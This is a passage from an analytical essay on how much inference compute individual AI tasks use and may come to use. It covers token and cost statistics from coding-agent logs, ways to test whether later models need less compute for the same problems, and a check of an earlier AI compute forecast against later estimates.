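Keeping the answer from later models is the hard part. The Navier–Stokes proof is public, and filtering it out of the training data wouldn't remove every paper and discussion that uses its ideas. A developer could instead solve a batch of less famous problems, keep the solutions secret for a year and then test its next model on the same problems, but it would risk losing credit to someone who published first.

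If the compute needed for a fixed task falls threefold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress suggests, a later model should need about a third of the original budget after one year and about a thousandth after six. A much faster fall would mean that a problem requires a millionfold budget only briefly.

Smaller versions of this test exist. Epoch AI's FrontierMath comparison matched two models' total scores, but the models may have solved different problems. McFadyen and colleagues also compared models only on tasks that all of them could solve, which is closer to a true repeat, and still found the token savings on the same four benchmarks.

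### Signs to watch in the meantime

The distribution of tokens per task is the best-documented measurement. In the Copilot logs, the agent wrote a median of 1,900 tokens per turn and read about 95% of its input from the cache. On the baseline model, that takes roughly 25 times as much compute as a one-shot answer if caching is counted, and 460 times as much if it isn't. The median turn would have to use about 2,000 to 40,000 times as much compute to reach 10^20 FLOP. The logs leave out reasoning tokens, so the true gap is smaller. These figures are also approximate because Liu and colleagues' totals are inconsistent, with 95 trillion tokens in the summary but 44.9 trillion input tokens in a table.

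Large tasks already take a disproportionate share of tokens and spending. Liu and colleagues found that 7.8% of sessions grew long enough for the agent to compress its history, and these used 44% of the tokens. In the public Claude and Codex logs used by SyFI TraceLab's *What does a coding session / request / step cost*, the median session cost $0.79, the average $11.80 and the 99th percentile $209. The most expensive 1% must therefore account for at least 18% of all spending. Hollick, in *The asymmetry of token consumption*, reports that a tenth of the users of Cursor, a code editor, consume nearly two-thirds of its tokens. These users may run larger tasks or just more of them.

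The largest runs are still a negligible share of total demand. Epoch AI cites an estimate that all providers process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion per second. The Navier–Stokes run's 130 billion output tokens equal about 26 seconds of that traffic. Even if the agents read 30 tokens for each one they wrote, the run's total would equal less than 15 minutes of traffic.

There is little evidence on what customers pay for very long runs. 500 million Fable 5.2 tokens cost $20,000, about a hundred times as much as the 99th-percentile session. Epoch AI reports that some Apple engineers may spend up to $300 a day on tokens, but that limit covers a day's work rather than a single task. If customers regularly bought single runs for $20,000 or more, that would be strong evidence that they find such budgets worthwhile.

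Developers hold most of the missing data: the size of their models, the compute used per task and the record of failed runs. OpenAI set a useful precedent by giving a total for all the problems it tried alongside Navier–Stokes, but it didn't break that total down by problem. Cloud companies hold some of the rest. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says it is unclear whether to count the compute that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to offer OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Only customers know whether the work was useful. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a forum post that estimates energy use from how much human work AI might do, singles out tokens per unit of useful work as poorly measured.

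### How earlier forecasts have done

Forecasts of total compute are much more common than forecasts of compute per task. One of the most detailed is Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario about rapid AI progress. In April 2025, Dean projected chip production from supply limits and then estimated how a leading AI company would divide its share. Readers can check the forecast's early years against Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) and its other estimates, treating OpenAI as the leading company.

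| | Dean's forecast | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| World AI chips, end of 2025 (in H100s) | 18 million | 20 million sold, about 16 million running |
| Leading company's compute spending, 2025 | $12.5 billion to $16 billion | $16 billion |
| The same, 2026 | $30 billion to $40 billion | about $50 billion committed |
| Share of its compute serving customers, 2025 | 30% | about half |

Dean's predictions were accurate about hardware but less accurate about how it would be used, which Dean had called "a best guess not an informed forecast". Dean predicted that the share of hardware used to serve customers would fall from 33% in 2024 to 13% by late 2027, but at OpenAI that share rose between 2024 and 2025.

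Some of the difference depends on what counts as inference. Dean's 2025 figures also include 20% of compute for models generating training data, 3% for automating research and 2% for monitoring. Adding these brings the share for all work that runs a trained model to 55%. The later figure is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that counting OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud might add around 25% to OpenAI's compute. All of the added compute is inference, so it would raise inference's share from half to 60%.

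Market analysts use different measures and give different dates for when inference overtakes training. Futurum Group's *Inference Climbs to 71.7% of AI Platforms Infrastructure Spend by 2030* (2026) puts the crossover in 2025, based on spending on managed services. McKinsey's *The future of AI workloads* expects it by 2030, based on computing work in data centres. ABI Research's *Cloud AI Inference Workload Capacity Consumption to Surpass Training by 2033* bases its forecast on power capacity in the cloud.

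None of these forecasts comes close to a millionfold increase in total demand. Futurum Group expects spending on inference to grow 4.6-fold between 2025 and 2030. Epoch AI projects that capacity for a fixed model will grow 3.4-fold a year, which would amount to about 1,500-fold from 2026 to 2032. Forecasts of inference's share can't test the claim about individual tasks, because many short requests could produce the same share as a few enormous ones.
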